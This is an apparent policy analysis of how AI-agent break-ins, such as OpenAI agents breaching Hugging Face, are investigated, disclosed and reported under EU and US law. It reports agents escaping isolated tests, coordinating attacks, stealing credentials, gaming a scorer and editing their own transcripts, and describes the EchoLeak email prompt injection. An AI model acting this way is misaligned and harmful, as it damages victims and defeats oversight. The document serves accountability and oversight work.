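At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* described a METR review as planned. By 9 September the two organisations had signed an agreement that gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with the investigators. They can extend the initial eight-week term by mutual agreement, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR considers necessary. METR will cover all four incidents, including the January one, which Anthropic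 has not yet studied in as much depth as the others.

These terms are broader than the ones OpenAI set. Transcripts from outside the incidents could show whether the Mythos 5 case was isolated. METR could also look for breaches that Anthropic's scan missed, which would be more informative than reviewing the four known ones again.

METR does not appear to have published any findings by early November. If the eight weeks began on 9 September, they ended on 4 November. METR released a report on Anthropic on 5 November, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, that report concerns the use of AI in the company's research and is separate from the investigation of the incidents.

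Judging by that separate report, much of the investigation may not reach the public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still share its main conclusions and describe what was missing. Break-ins may involve fewer commercial secrets than research methods do, but an account of how training shaped the models would probably raise the same concern.

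AISI also intends to have METR review its case. In August the two were still working out the scope.

### Manifold Security's ledger

The broadest measure of these disclosures comes from Manifold Security, a start-up that keeps a ledger of publicly reported incidents in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* gives the results for 59 incidents that took place between July 2025 and September 2026, as they stood on 30 October:

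- The median time from the first action in an incident to its disclosure was 70 days.
- 24% of the incidents, or about 14, had a fully disclosed root cause.
- 12%, or about seven, had a disclosure of the exact model and version.
- Companies had not fully revealed 92% of the "core details" of the agents' set-up, such as their instructions and reasoning settings.

IT Brew does not explain how Manifold searched for incidents, what it counted as harmful or how it decided whether a disclosure was full. The scoring matters because one scorer could reasonably mark a case as fully explained while another marked the same case as unexplained. Anthropic, for example, has explained the misconfiguration but not what in training made Mythos 5 reason as it did.

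The true median delay for incidents of this kind is probably longer than 70 days, though nobody can say by how much, because that figure covers only disclosed incidents. If companies were still keeping 20 more incidents secret, the median for all 79 would be the 40th-shortest delay instead of the 30th. Recent incidents also lower the figure, because an event from September could enter the ledger by 30 October only if it was disclosed in less than 60 days.

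Faster disclosure isn't always better. Anthropic published its first account within days of finding the incidents, but had to withdraw part of the diagnosis six weeks later. Judged by the ledger's median, that first account would count as a good result. The ledger would be more useful if it gave separate dates for the first notice and the full explanation, and also recorded when the operator told the affected organisation.

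Manifold has a commercial interest in the subject because it benefits if such incidents look common and badly explained. SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026) describes it as a start-up with an AI detection and response platform. Harff's *An AI agent leaked Instagram and Facebook user data* reports that Manifold also sells software that alerts developers when their agents stray, and that it raised $8 million at its launch. The low figures for root causes and model versions are still plausible, and others could check them by scoring the same 59 public accounts.

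### Why the totals cannot be added

In May, METR published a collection of 44 misalignment incidents, which is not a count of breaches. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the incidents came from public documents such as system cards, private reports by companies, and cheating in METR's own tests. METR rates each incident on scales of overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond the user's intended limits) and deceptiveness (the steps it took to avoid detection).

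An agent that cheated in one of METR's tests and lied about it could score highly on both scales without entering anyone else's system. An agent that broke into a company because it believed it had permission might not belong in METR's collection, but it would fit Manifold's description if it did harm. METR's private reports make its collection harder for outsiders to verify, although they may include conduct that companies would never have published.

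The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find AI incidents in news coverage. It covers many kinds of harm, such as fraud with faked voices or discrimination by an automated system, as well as hazards that could have led to harm. Most of these events do not involve computer break-ins. Because the monitor relies on the press, a rise in its total could mean more incidents or more reporting about AI.

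Adding the three totals would count some events twice and mix break-ins with other conduct. The totals also cover different periods, since METR published its collection two months before the Hugging Face breach.

Even a single source can yield different totals, depending on whether one counts incidents, runs or actions. AISI describes one incident involving 10 runs and 19 actions, and cautions that the 19 actions were not separate incidents. Anthropic treats four runs by Opus 4.7 against the same company as one incident, which gives a total of four incidents, but counting runs would give seven.

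## Why outside investigators obtain so little evidence

Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the organisations that ran the agents. To check what those organisations reported, an outsider would also need records from several others, and researchers usually have no legal right to any of these records.

### Who holds the records

| Holder | Main records | In the Hugging Face breach |
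| --- | --- | --- |
| Affected organisation | Telemetry from its own machines | Hugging Face |
| Operator | Transcripts, instructions and settings | OpenAI |
| Model provider | Weights, earlier versions, training data and customer account records | OpenAI again |
| Intermediaries | Fragments of traffic and stored files | Modal and its customer, a storage platform and several public web services |
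| Police | What victims report and what the law lets them demand | The agencies that Hugging Face informed |

One part of the attack shows how this scatters the evidence. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes an agent that used a public testing service to build a very long web address containing a small program. The agent then asked a screenshot service to open the address. The program fetched data from Hugging Face, and the agent read cloud storage credentials off the screenshot that the service returned.

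Hugging Face's log of that request would presumably point to the screenshot service. The screenshot service may have recorded which system ordered the screenshot, but not why. OpenAI's transcript contains the agent's reasoning, but it can't show what else was happening on Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts and still relied on the two companies' timelines for some technical details of the attack.

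OpenAI had the advantage of being both operator and provider. A business that rents its model would have the transcripts, but the provider would have the training records that might explain the agent's tendencies. The business would need the provider's help to establish both what happened and why.

### Experts hired through lawyers

OpenAI describes CrowdStrike as one of the outside experts "retained to assist counsel". In US law, that arrangement can keep an expert's findings confidential. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and can extend to a consultant who helps the lawyer give that advice. Work-product protection covers material that lawyers and their consultants prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Either protection may keep a forensic report from people who sue the company.

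Hiring experts through outside lawyers is common. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) cites CrowdStrike's figure that outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations in 2020.

The protection can fail. In 2019, an intruder stole data on 100 million customers of the US bank Capital One. The bank and its law firm hired Mandiant to investigate under the law firm's direction. In 2020, a federal court still ordered the bank to give Mandiant's report to customers who were suing it, because the bank had not shown that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of a lawsuit. Mandiant had already been under contract to the bank before the breach, and the report had gone to technical staff and managers as well as lawyers. Lawfare's *What's Good for Litigation Isn't Necessarily Good for Cybersecurity* describes a similar defeat for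 the law firm Clark Hill.

In 2015, the retailer Target kept the findings of one breach investigation confidential by running two. It accepted that the people suing it could see the investigation required by the payment card industry, and the court protected the other, which a separate team had carried out for Target's lawyers. The Circuit Rider, a legal journal, discusses three cases in which courts upheld privilege. In all three, the lawyers' consultants had not shared their work with the company's incident response team. The safest way to keep findings confidential may therefore be to withhold them from the people who have to fix the systems.

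By this standard, a claim of privilege over CrowdStrike's work might be weak. OpenAI says that its advisers, including CrowdStrike, also helped identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures, which looks like ordinary business advice. But a court would consider the question only if someone sued and asked for the documents, so a researcher who isn't suing can't get a ruling on it.

More evidence is lost because nobody writes a report. Schwarcz and colleagues conducted 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to write one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in less than 5% of cases, because "we would have to document all the screw ups". Sharing a privileged document can also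 end its protection, so lawyers preferred to brief insurers and regulators orally. An insurance broker said lawyers showed insurers slides but would not let them take photographs.

These interviews can't show how common such practices are, and they predate the breaches by AI companies' agents. Still, an operator may have even more reason for caution. In an ordinary breach, the victim usually has the best records. When an agent breaks into another company, the operator has the transcripts and may also be liable for the damage, as Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026) points out.

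Schwarcz and colleagues propose that the law protect what responders write after a breach, whether or not a lawyer hired them, and in return require companies to disclose specified forensic evidence. An AI operator could then keep investigators' opinions confidential but would have to disclose the relevant transcripts and logs. One drawback is that people harmed by a breach would lose access to candid assessments that might help them in court. Legislators would also have to decide which evidence to specify, and a list written for chatbots might omit messages between agents.

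US law lets companies report some incidents to the federal government without giving up privilege, but this protection does not cover sharing the same material with an insurer or an independent researcher.

### Trade secrets

A developer may also withhold facts that would help its competitors. For this reason, OpenAI redacted details from METR's report, including part of one agent's name and some of the numbers. Readers know that about 700 agents joined the attack and OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" on the test. The share that took part would be 3.5% if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, but 0.8% if it launched 90,000. Someone comparing the model with another developer's would need a more precise figure.

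METR's partial remedy was to mark the gaps it considered important. This is almost no burden, but readers have to trust the researchers' judgement. OpenAI could also publish ranges. For example, stating that between 2% and 4% of the agents joined would reveal a little about the scale of its testing, but less than an exact percentage, which anyone could combine with the figure of 700 to work out the total number of agents.

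### Contracts that don't cover investigations

A company that rents a model may have no right to the provider's help with an investigation. Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026) warns that contracts with AI vendors may not mention forensic cooperation. The article is mainly about attacks on AI systems, but a company whose rented agent had broken into someone else's network would have the same problem. Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that providers have no standard way to disclose evidence to outside investigators, so the parties may have to negotiate disclosure during the emergency.

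The obvious remedy is for the customer and provider to agree on terms beforehand, as Legal 500 recommends. A useful clause would list the records the provider keeps, set a deadline for preserving them after an incident, and let the customer share them with an independent investigator. A large bank could probably negotiate such a clause, while a small retailer would have to accept the provider's standard terms.

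Such a clause would not help an affected organisation that has no contract with the operator. Hugging Face was unusual because OpenAI was one of its customers, so Hugging Face's terms of service could have required OpenAI to cooperate.

The payment card industry offers a stronger model. Its security standard, which businesses accept by contract, requires an investigation by a certified firm after a breach of card data, and the results go to the industry's council. A similar rule for AI would need someone to certify investigators and a body with power over AI developers. Merchants must comply to keep accepting cards, but it is not clear who could put similar pressure on a company like OpenAI. Companies might also pay for a second, confidential investigation, as Target did, although the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed thought that running two was too expensive.

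### Records that no longer exist

Some evidence is deleted before anyone asks for it. The median time to public disclosure in Manifold's ledger is 70 days. If an affected organisation first heard of an incident at that point, and the provider deleted prompts after 30 days, the prompts would have been gone for 40 days.

Evidence can also disappear during the response. Wijk and colleagues saw no message board activity between 26 June and 6 July because, according to OpenAI, rebuilding the package store had wiped the board. OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps from that period. OpenAI had preserved the old system's storage before the rebuild, so an outsider could still check this assurance if that copy includes the messages.

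Keeping more records of tests should be cheap. At two million tokens per transcript and about four bytes per token, 50,000 transcripts would take up roughly 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Keeping records from commercial services is harder because customers' prompts may contain medical details, passwords or business plans. Keeping every prompt for a year would intrude on many people's privacy to preserve evidence about a few incidents, and would give thieves more to steal.

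A narrower rule would require a provider to preserve the records of particular accounts and dates once it receives a credible report. Legal 500's guidance on AI-driven incidents includes messages between agents as well as the usual prompts and tool records. Providers would need staff to assess the reports, and the rule would fail whenever the victim didn't know which provider to notify.

### Models that outsiders cannot run

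Even with complete transcripts, an investigator can't test an explanation if the model is no longer available. METR's researchers ran into this problem after OpenAI had locked away the main model. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend a signed digital fingerprint of the weights, which would make it easy to confirm later that a stored model was the one involved, but this only helps if someone is allowed to run the model. METR asks for that access in its framework, and a developer could provide it by keeping a sealed copy and running it on isolated machines, with outsiders choosing the tests.

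The danger of a rerun is considerable, because OpenAI's agents escaped from an environment that was also supposed to be isolated. The rerun would need machines with no connection to any outside network, and thieves would want the sealed copy. I expect the explanation would be worth this expense for a model that had attacked another company, but probably not for a minor incident.

### Good reasons to withhold evidence

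Transcripts of a break-in can contain instructions for repeating it. Publishing the full transcripts in July, before JFrog had a fix, could have helped criminals attack other companies that run Artifactory. OpenAI described the flaws in August, after working with JFrog on the patches. This reason for secrecy mostly disappears once users have had time to install a patch.

Privacy is a more lasting concern. The agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's internal messaging platform and rows from private datasets, and some of this material may appear in transcripts or logs. Any personal information in it would remain sensitive even after Hugging Face cancelled the credentials. Removing it from more than a thousand very long transcripts would take a lot of work, and an automated search might miss some of it.

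A criminal inquiry can also justify withholding evidence. Hugging Face reported the breach to the police before it knew who was responsible, and publishing all its evidence then could have helped a human intruder destroy records or avoid arrest. This reason became much weaker when OpenAI identified itself on 21 July.

None of these concerns requires excluding all outside investigators. METR's researchers read unredacted transcripts at OpenAI's offices, which protected the contents, but the public could not check the researchers' interpretation. A company could also list what it has withheld, with a reason and a review date for each item. Someone would have to maintain the list, and even describing a withheld item might reveal too much about an unpatched flaw.

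### Investigators who depend on goodwill

METR needs developers to invite it back, and it acknowledges that this influenced its handling of the OpenAI report. Ordinary breach investigations suggest how such dependence can affect what investigators write. Some investigators told Schwarcz and colleagues that they avoided mentioning a client's vulnerabilities to please the lawyers. One recalled arguing for two or three days over whether he could write that a server was vulnerable. METR refuses payment, which removes one source of pressure but means it has to find other funding for its work.

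Giving investigators a legal right of access would reduce their dependence on goodwill, but it could also leave them with less written evidence. After the Capital One ruling, the share of one lawyer's cases with a written report fell from about 75% to less than 25%. An AI developer might similarly stop saving agents' reasoning if outsiders could demand it. A right of access would therefore need an accompanying duty to keep records, and both would be expensive to enforce.

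Private pressure has occasionally led companies to share forensic evidence. Schwarcz and colleagues heard of a foreign insurer that refused to pay a claim until it saw the forensic report, which the insured company then handed over. Insurers could make an independent investigation a condition of covering AI agents, but several interviewees thought insurers had been reluctant to demand forensic findings because they might lose business.

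## What must be reported and what a report should contain

Two kinds of law can require someone to report an AI-involved breach. AI laws require a developer to report serious harm or danger involving its models. Breach-notification laws require the organisation that held the stolen data to report the loss, regardless of who took the data. Reports made under either kind of law may stay confidential.

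| Rule | Trigger | First deadline | Recipient | What becomes public |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with its Code of Practice | A serious incident involving one of the most capable general-purpose models | 2–15 days, or 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Nothing automatically |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, an authority such as the police | An anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
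| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The office's yearly reports |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | The data protection authority, and the people affected if the risk is high | Nothing automatically |
| California's breach-notification law | Theft of certain unencrypted personal data | 30 days | The residents affected, and the attorney general if there are more than 500 | Sample notices on the attorney general's website |

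### The European duty

Article 55 of the EU AI Act has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers under it a year later. It requires reports "without undue delay" but doesn't set a deadline in days. Those deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code, and the Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

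Under the Code, reproduced on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the time limit for reporting starts when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The first report covers the dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence, the developer's response and any action it recommends to the authorities. The developer then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds a root cause analysis and any related patterns, such as near misses. If a developer doesn't have some of the information yet, it can say so in the report instead of delaying it.

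The Commission published a template for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. act legal points out that the template has no field to mark a report as initial, intermediate or final.

The Code and the Act leave it unclear whether some break-ins must be reported. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death or serious damage to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting "a serious cybersecurity breach", which is not on that list, but it also provides that the Act's definitions prevail. If an agent steals passwords without causing any of the listed harms, there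 might therefore be a deadline for reporting the theft but no clear duty to report it.

Article 73 of the Act creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, which include some used in hiring or medicine. It uses the same definition, so it does not cover a compromised agent that causes none of the listed harms, as Pustozerova and colleagues note. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover reports under Article 55.

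### California and New York

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power. It recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
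- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Only the last of these can apply before anyone has been harmed. Developers can report incidents confidentially through Cal OES, the Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts the reports from public records requests. The office's yearly summary must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, according to the codified text at Counsel Stack, a legal database. Members of the public can report incidents too, so one that a developer doesn't recognise can still be reported.

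New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law, SB 315, use the same term. New York's deadline is much shorter, but it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, so a developer that takes three weeks to decide could still report on time.

### Duties that apply whoever the intruder is

Breach-notification laws apply whether a person or an AI agent broke in. Under the GDPR, the organisation responsible for the personal data reports to its data protection authority and can supply details in stages. California's law covers a narrower range of personal data, such as a name with an identity number or a username with its password. US-listed companies must also disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material to investors.

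Some industries have additional rules. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, financial firms must report major technology incidents on standard forms. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that a financial firm must file an additional report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act only if an incident involving its AI system affects fundamental rights.

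None of these laws requires the operator of an intruding agent to explain the agent's conduct. A company whose agent stole another company's customer records might have nothing to report under them, because the duty to report the loss falls on the company that held the records.

### The July breach under each rule

Suppose all these rules had been fully in force in July 2026 and had covered both companies. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, so it had learned of the breach by then at the latest. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July.

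| Rule | Who would report | Due by | Did the facts require it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU Code of Practice | OpenAI | 25 July | Arguably, through GPT-5.6 Sol |
| SB 53 | OpenAI | 4 August | No, according to a state official |
| RAISE Act | OpenAI | 23 July, if it reached a decision on 20 July | Unclear |
| GDPR | Hugging Face | 19 July at the latest | If personal data was exposed and people were at risk |
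| California's breach law | Hugging Face | 15 August at the latest | Only if the data was of a listed kind |

The listed-company rule would not have applied, because neither company's shares were publicly traded at the time.

What Hugging Face had to report depended on what the agents had taken. KQED reported that, days after the company's disclosure, it was still unclear whether they had taken customer or partner data. The rows they obtained from private datasets may have included personal data. A report from Hugging Face would have described the loss, but it would not have explained why the agents attacked unless OpenAI supplied that information.

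At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. The Institute for Law & AI, however, calls it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the laws in California, New York or Illinois.

Snow's view looks right for three of SB 53's four kinds of incident, since nobody died or was injured and no one has reported damage close to $1 billion. The fourth, which covers deception, is harder to rule out. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, but not to test whether agents would escape OpenAI's own controls, so the exception for tests may not apply. The agents also aimed to fool what they took to be an automated scorer. But METR found that they rarely tried to deceive people. A prosecutor would also have to argue that misleading a scorer subverts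 the developer's "controls or monitoring" and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

OpenAI told the public on 21 July, before any reporting deadline that might have applied, so a reporting duty would not have sped up disclosure. Such a duty could have entitled an authority to a root cause analysis and regular updates, although only the European rules clearly require these.

An earlier report might have made more difference. If OpenAI had treated the takeover of Artifactory, its package store, on 5 July as a serious breach caused by its own models, the Code's five-day reporting deadline would have fallen on 10 July, one day before the agents first took secrets from Hugging Face. A regulator would hardly have had time to act. But to describe the chain of events, OpenAI's staff would have had to ask how the agents got in, and they might have found the message board that some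 colleagues had already seen. Under the Code, near misses appear only in later reports about a serious incident, so the alert of 27 June would not have needed its own report.

### Where internal testing falls outside the definitions

Most of the agents in the July breach ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could therefore argue that Article 55 did not cover the research model, however much damage it did.

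Two passages can be used to argue against this. *Recital 115*, in the EU AI Act's explanatory introduction, mentions incidents caused by "the development or use of the model", and the Code covers the "entire model lifecycle". They support the argument more strongly for a model that the developer later sells than for one that never leaves the laboratory.

The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI was already selling it. The Code counts versions with few or no safeguards as versions of the same model, so Sol would still be covered with its filters switched off for a test. Sol ran only about 5% of the agents involved, but the Code also covers models that contribute indirectly to an incident. This argument would not apply if the research model had acted alone.

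California's SB 53 has a different gap. It covers unreleased models, and its reporting form includes a question about whether an incident was associated with a model's internal use. But in Snow's view, the July breach did too little harm to meet the reporting threshold. If the same model had attacked a hospital and someone had been injured, OpenAI would have had a much clearer duty to report.

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had previously opposed. The company wants developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The proposal, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, mentions monitoring but not reporting. Unless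 legislators also changed the definition of a critical safety incident, a developer could detect another such breach and still have no duty to tell the state.

Reporting rules can also leave a gap when someone other than the developer tests a model. AISI was running the agents when Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. SB 53 places the duty to report on the developer, which may not know what happened on a tester's machines. The Code partly addresses this by requiring developers to make it easier for users and other third parties to report incidents.

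Attacks directed by people raise fewer problems of definition, but the first report can be due before the investigation is finished. Anthropic took ten days to map the Chinese espionage campaign it detected in September 2025. If it had known from the start that Claude had contributed to a serious breach, its first report under the Code would have been due halfway through that work.

### What ordinary forms leave out

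SB 53 requires the state's reporting form to cover the date of the event, why it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A state official could use this information to decide whether to call the developer, but not to work out why the model acted as it did.

Most security forms assume that an attacker exploited a weakness in a system. To describe an agent's conduct, a report also has to cover a long sequence of decisions. *Beyond Predictable Paths*, by Pustozerova and colleagues, draws on 23 experts to list 17 things that investigators should know about an agent. They fall into three groups:

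- **The agent and what it did.** This includes messages between the agent and its user, its reasoning, the data it read and changed, where outside data came from, and how much it could do without human approval.
- **What it was able to do.** This includes its tools, identity and access tokens, its effects on the operating system, the limits on what it should trust, and the chain of people or agents that gave it the task.
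- **Other agents and components.** This includes the planned arrangement of agents, the arrangement that actually formed, how they coordinated and what they told each other.

The list repeatedly distinguishes a system's design from what the system did in the incident. An agent may have permission to use ten tools but cause the incident with one. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents cooperated, although OpenAI had designed each one to work alone. If a form had a single box for "system architecture", operators would probably fill it in with the design, because they already have a document that describes it.

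Pustozerova and colleagues wrote mainly about agents that outsiders have attacked. They suggest that their description of an agent could also be used for incidents like OpenAI's and Anthropic's, in which the agent was the intruder. They haven't tested the list on real reports, and they leave open which items should be mandatory.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) instead starts from three kinds of possible cause: system factors, such as training and standing instructions; contextual factors, such as an unclear task or planted text; and cognitive errors, such as overlooking a warning. It matches each kind to the records that could reveal it. A user's prompt mainly helps identify contextual factors, while the model's reasoning and actions can help identify all three. However, written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

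Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Microsoft fixed it after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the instructions from a genuine request, or had recognised them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The two faults may need different remedies. To identify which one occurred, an investigator would need the email, the prompts and outputs between each step, and Copilot's reasoning. To check the fix, they would also need documents on Copilot's defences before and after the change.

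The OECD's common reporting framework has 29 criteria and covers AI incidents of every kind. The AI Act's reporting rules are meant to align with it where possible. A common framework makes it easier to compare incidents as different as those involving a biased hiring tool and a faulty medical device, but it is too general to record how hundreds of agents divided up a break-in. The OECD would probably class the early warnings at OpenAI as hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm, rather than as incidents.

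Research on reporting has tended to treat safety and security separately, although the July breach involved both. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), for example, covers safety and rights but excludes cases where outsiders compromise an AI system.

### Filling in the form for Hugging Face

The Hugging Face breach is an easy test of the proposed fields because so much about it is public. OpenAI's report alone is 37 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). In the table, the first three fields come from the EU Code, the next three from Ezell and colleagues, and the last four from Pustozerova and colleagues.

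| Field | What the public knows | State of the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start and end | 9–13 July, with a six-hour disagreement about the start | Filled |
| Harm and victims | Hugging Face's losses in detail; OpenAI calls one storage platform only "Organization 1" | Partly filled |
| Root cause | OpenAI's explanation, which no outsider has tested by rerunning the main model | Partly filled |
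| Exact model and version | GPT-5.6 Sol, and an internal research model "comparable in scale" | Partly filled |
| Time of each action | Hugging Face's timeline; OpenAI's transcripts lack these times | Partly filled |
| Changes in training | A few flawed training tasks, without the full history | Mostly blank |
| Planned and actual autonomy | Agents meant to work alone; about 700 joined an attack | Filled |
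| Chain of delegation | One coordinator's work reached nine of 30 sampled agents | Partly filled |
| Reasoning | Short quotations from about 1,300 transcripts | Mostly blank |
| Messages between agents | Excerpts from about 63,000 messages | Mostly blank |

The emptiest fields are those meant for the evidence an outsider would need to check the account of what happened, which is given in the most complete fields. Some blanks are reasonable in a public document, but a confidential report could have included the reasoning and messages, or stated how an authorised investigator could see them. The missing times are a different problem, because a reporting duty that begins after the incident can't recover details the operator never recorded or can't reconstruct.

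### How much to ask for

OpenAI and METR published their reports 37 days after OpenAI made the connection. No company could produce that much in 72 hours, and staff who tried would have less time to stop the agents. The Code sensibly calls for basic facts first and a root cause later.

The developer's first report on an incident involving an agent would be more useful if it also stated whether the agent had exceeded its instructions, whether copies of the model were still running, and which records would soon be deleted. The last is urgent because some records are kept only briefly. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. If a developer discovered an incident on the day it happened and reported it 15 days later, an investigator would have only 15 more days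 to request prompts that hadn't been flagged as violations.

The AI Act requires operators of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months, but it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory. Pustozerova and colleagues add that six months may be too short if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually. Signatories of the Code must keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, but someone has to recognise the incident before the ordinary logs are deleted.

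Detailed reports can also do damage. The experts' list includes the tokens an agent used to log in, and anyone who steals a report containing a working token could log in with it. A report could instead include a fingerprint of the token, which would let investigators match records but not log in. Pustozerova and colleagues describe an attack in which someone targets a company's agent just to force a report that reveals the company's trade secrets. They also warn that agents might alter logs to hide their actions. Some of OpenAI's agents did alter their own transcripts, so a report should identify which records the agent could have edited.

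For published reports, the same experts recommend broad categories instead of free text, so that readers can't identify the company. Preventing identification is hard with so few cases. Six yes-or-no fields allow 64 combinations, more than the 59 incidents in Manifold Security's ledger, so even a short form could single out many of them. Broader categories would make fewer cases identifiable, but readers might not be able to tell a lone agent from a coordinated group.

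It makes more sense to separate what a developer reports from what it preserves. Ezell and colleagues would put redacted logs, the exact model version and a description of the tools in the report. The developer would keep the full records and, if the incident was serious enough, let investigators examine those records and the model under secure conditions. This limits the paperwork and the number of people who see sensitive material, but only the investigators could check whether the developer had redacted too much.

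Fear of blame could still lead companies to report as little as possible. The Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal is cautious about whether this will hold in practice. European aviation makes reports mandatory, but protects the people who make them and removes identifying details. The protection may be harder to transfer to AI. A pilot who reports a mistake is usually one employee among many, whereas the report on an AI model's break-in would come from the company that may have to pay for the damage.

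## Who could collect, share and investigate incident reports

A single channel for incident information is unlikely to meet everyone's needs. When Hugging Face disclosed its breach on 16 July 2026, it needed to find someone who recognised the traces in its logs. A regulator would have wanted to know whether the danger was over, and anyone trying to explain the attack needed the transcripts and, ideally, the model. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body with six large AI companies as members. Its brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) recommends keeping information sharing separate from incident reporting, because companies will share less if sharing can trigger a duty to report.

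| | Sharing among defenders | Reporting to government | Independent investigation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who takes part | Companies that have joined a scheme | The developer and one or more agencies | Investigators and everyone who holds records |
| What evidence moves | Indicators of compromise, flaws, attack methods | An account of the incident, with later updates | Transcripts, logs, interviews, access to the model |
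| What protects the reporter | Limits on who may use the information and for what | Confidentiality, where the law grants it | Findings that assign no legal fault |
| What the public learns | Usually nothing | At most a summary, in most schemes | A report, perhaps with redactions |

### Sharing among defenders

Many industries exchange warnings through an information sharing and analysis centre. A bank that finds a malicious address in its logs can pass it to other banks within minutes, often anonymously. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed such a centre for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). In 2024, MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened a scheme for organisations to share anonymised accounts of attacks on AI systems. Both focus on threats to AI security, so a company whose own agent has broken out of a test might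 not think to alert either one.

The Frontier Model Forum's scheme involves developers more directly. In March 2025 its members (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) agreed to share three kinds of information: flaws such as ways around a model's safeguards, threats from people trying to steal or tamper with models, and dangerous capabilities, including a model's ability to act autonomously. Recipients may use the information only for nine listed safety and security purposes. The Forum reports that sharing has led to concrete improvements at member firms, but does not describe them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found the details of the scheme's implementation and use unclear.

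Hugging Face is not on the list of members. If it had belonged to an exchange that OpenAI also used, and had posted the intruder's traces there on 16 July, OpenAI could have searched its own systems for them and perhaps found a match that day. This would have been too late to help Hugging Face, but OpenAI might have stopped its test before 19 July, when agents were attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. This assumes that Hugging Face had already found those traces when it disclosed the breach.

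An exchange for sharing reports of AI-involved breaches would need to include the companies that agents are likely to break into, such as cloud services and code-hosting sites. A larger membership makes leaks more likely, which matters most when the intruder is a person who could change methods after reading a leaked warning.

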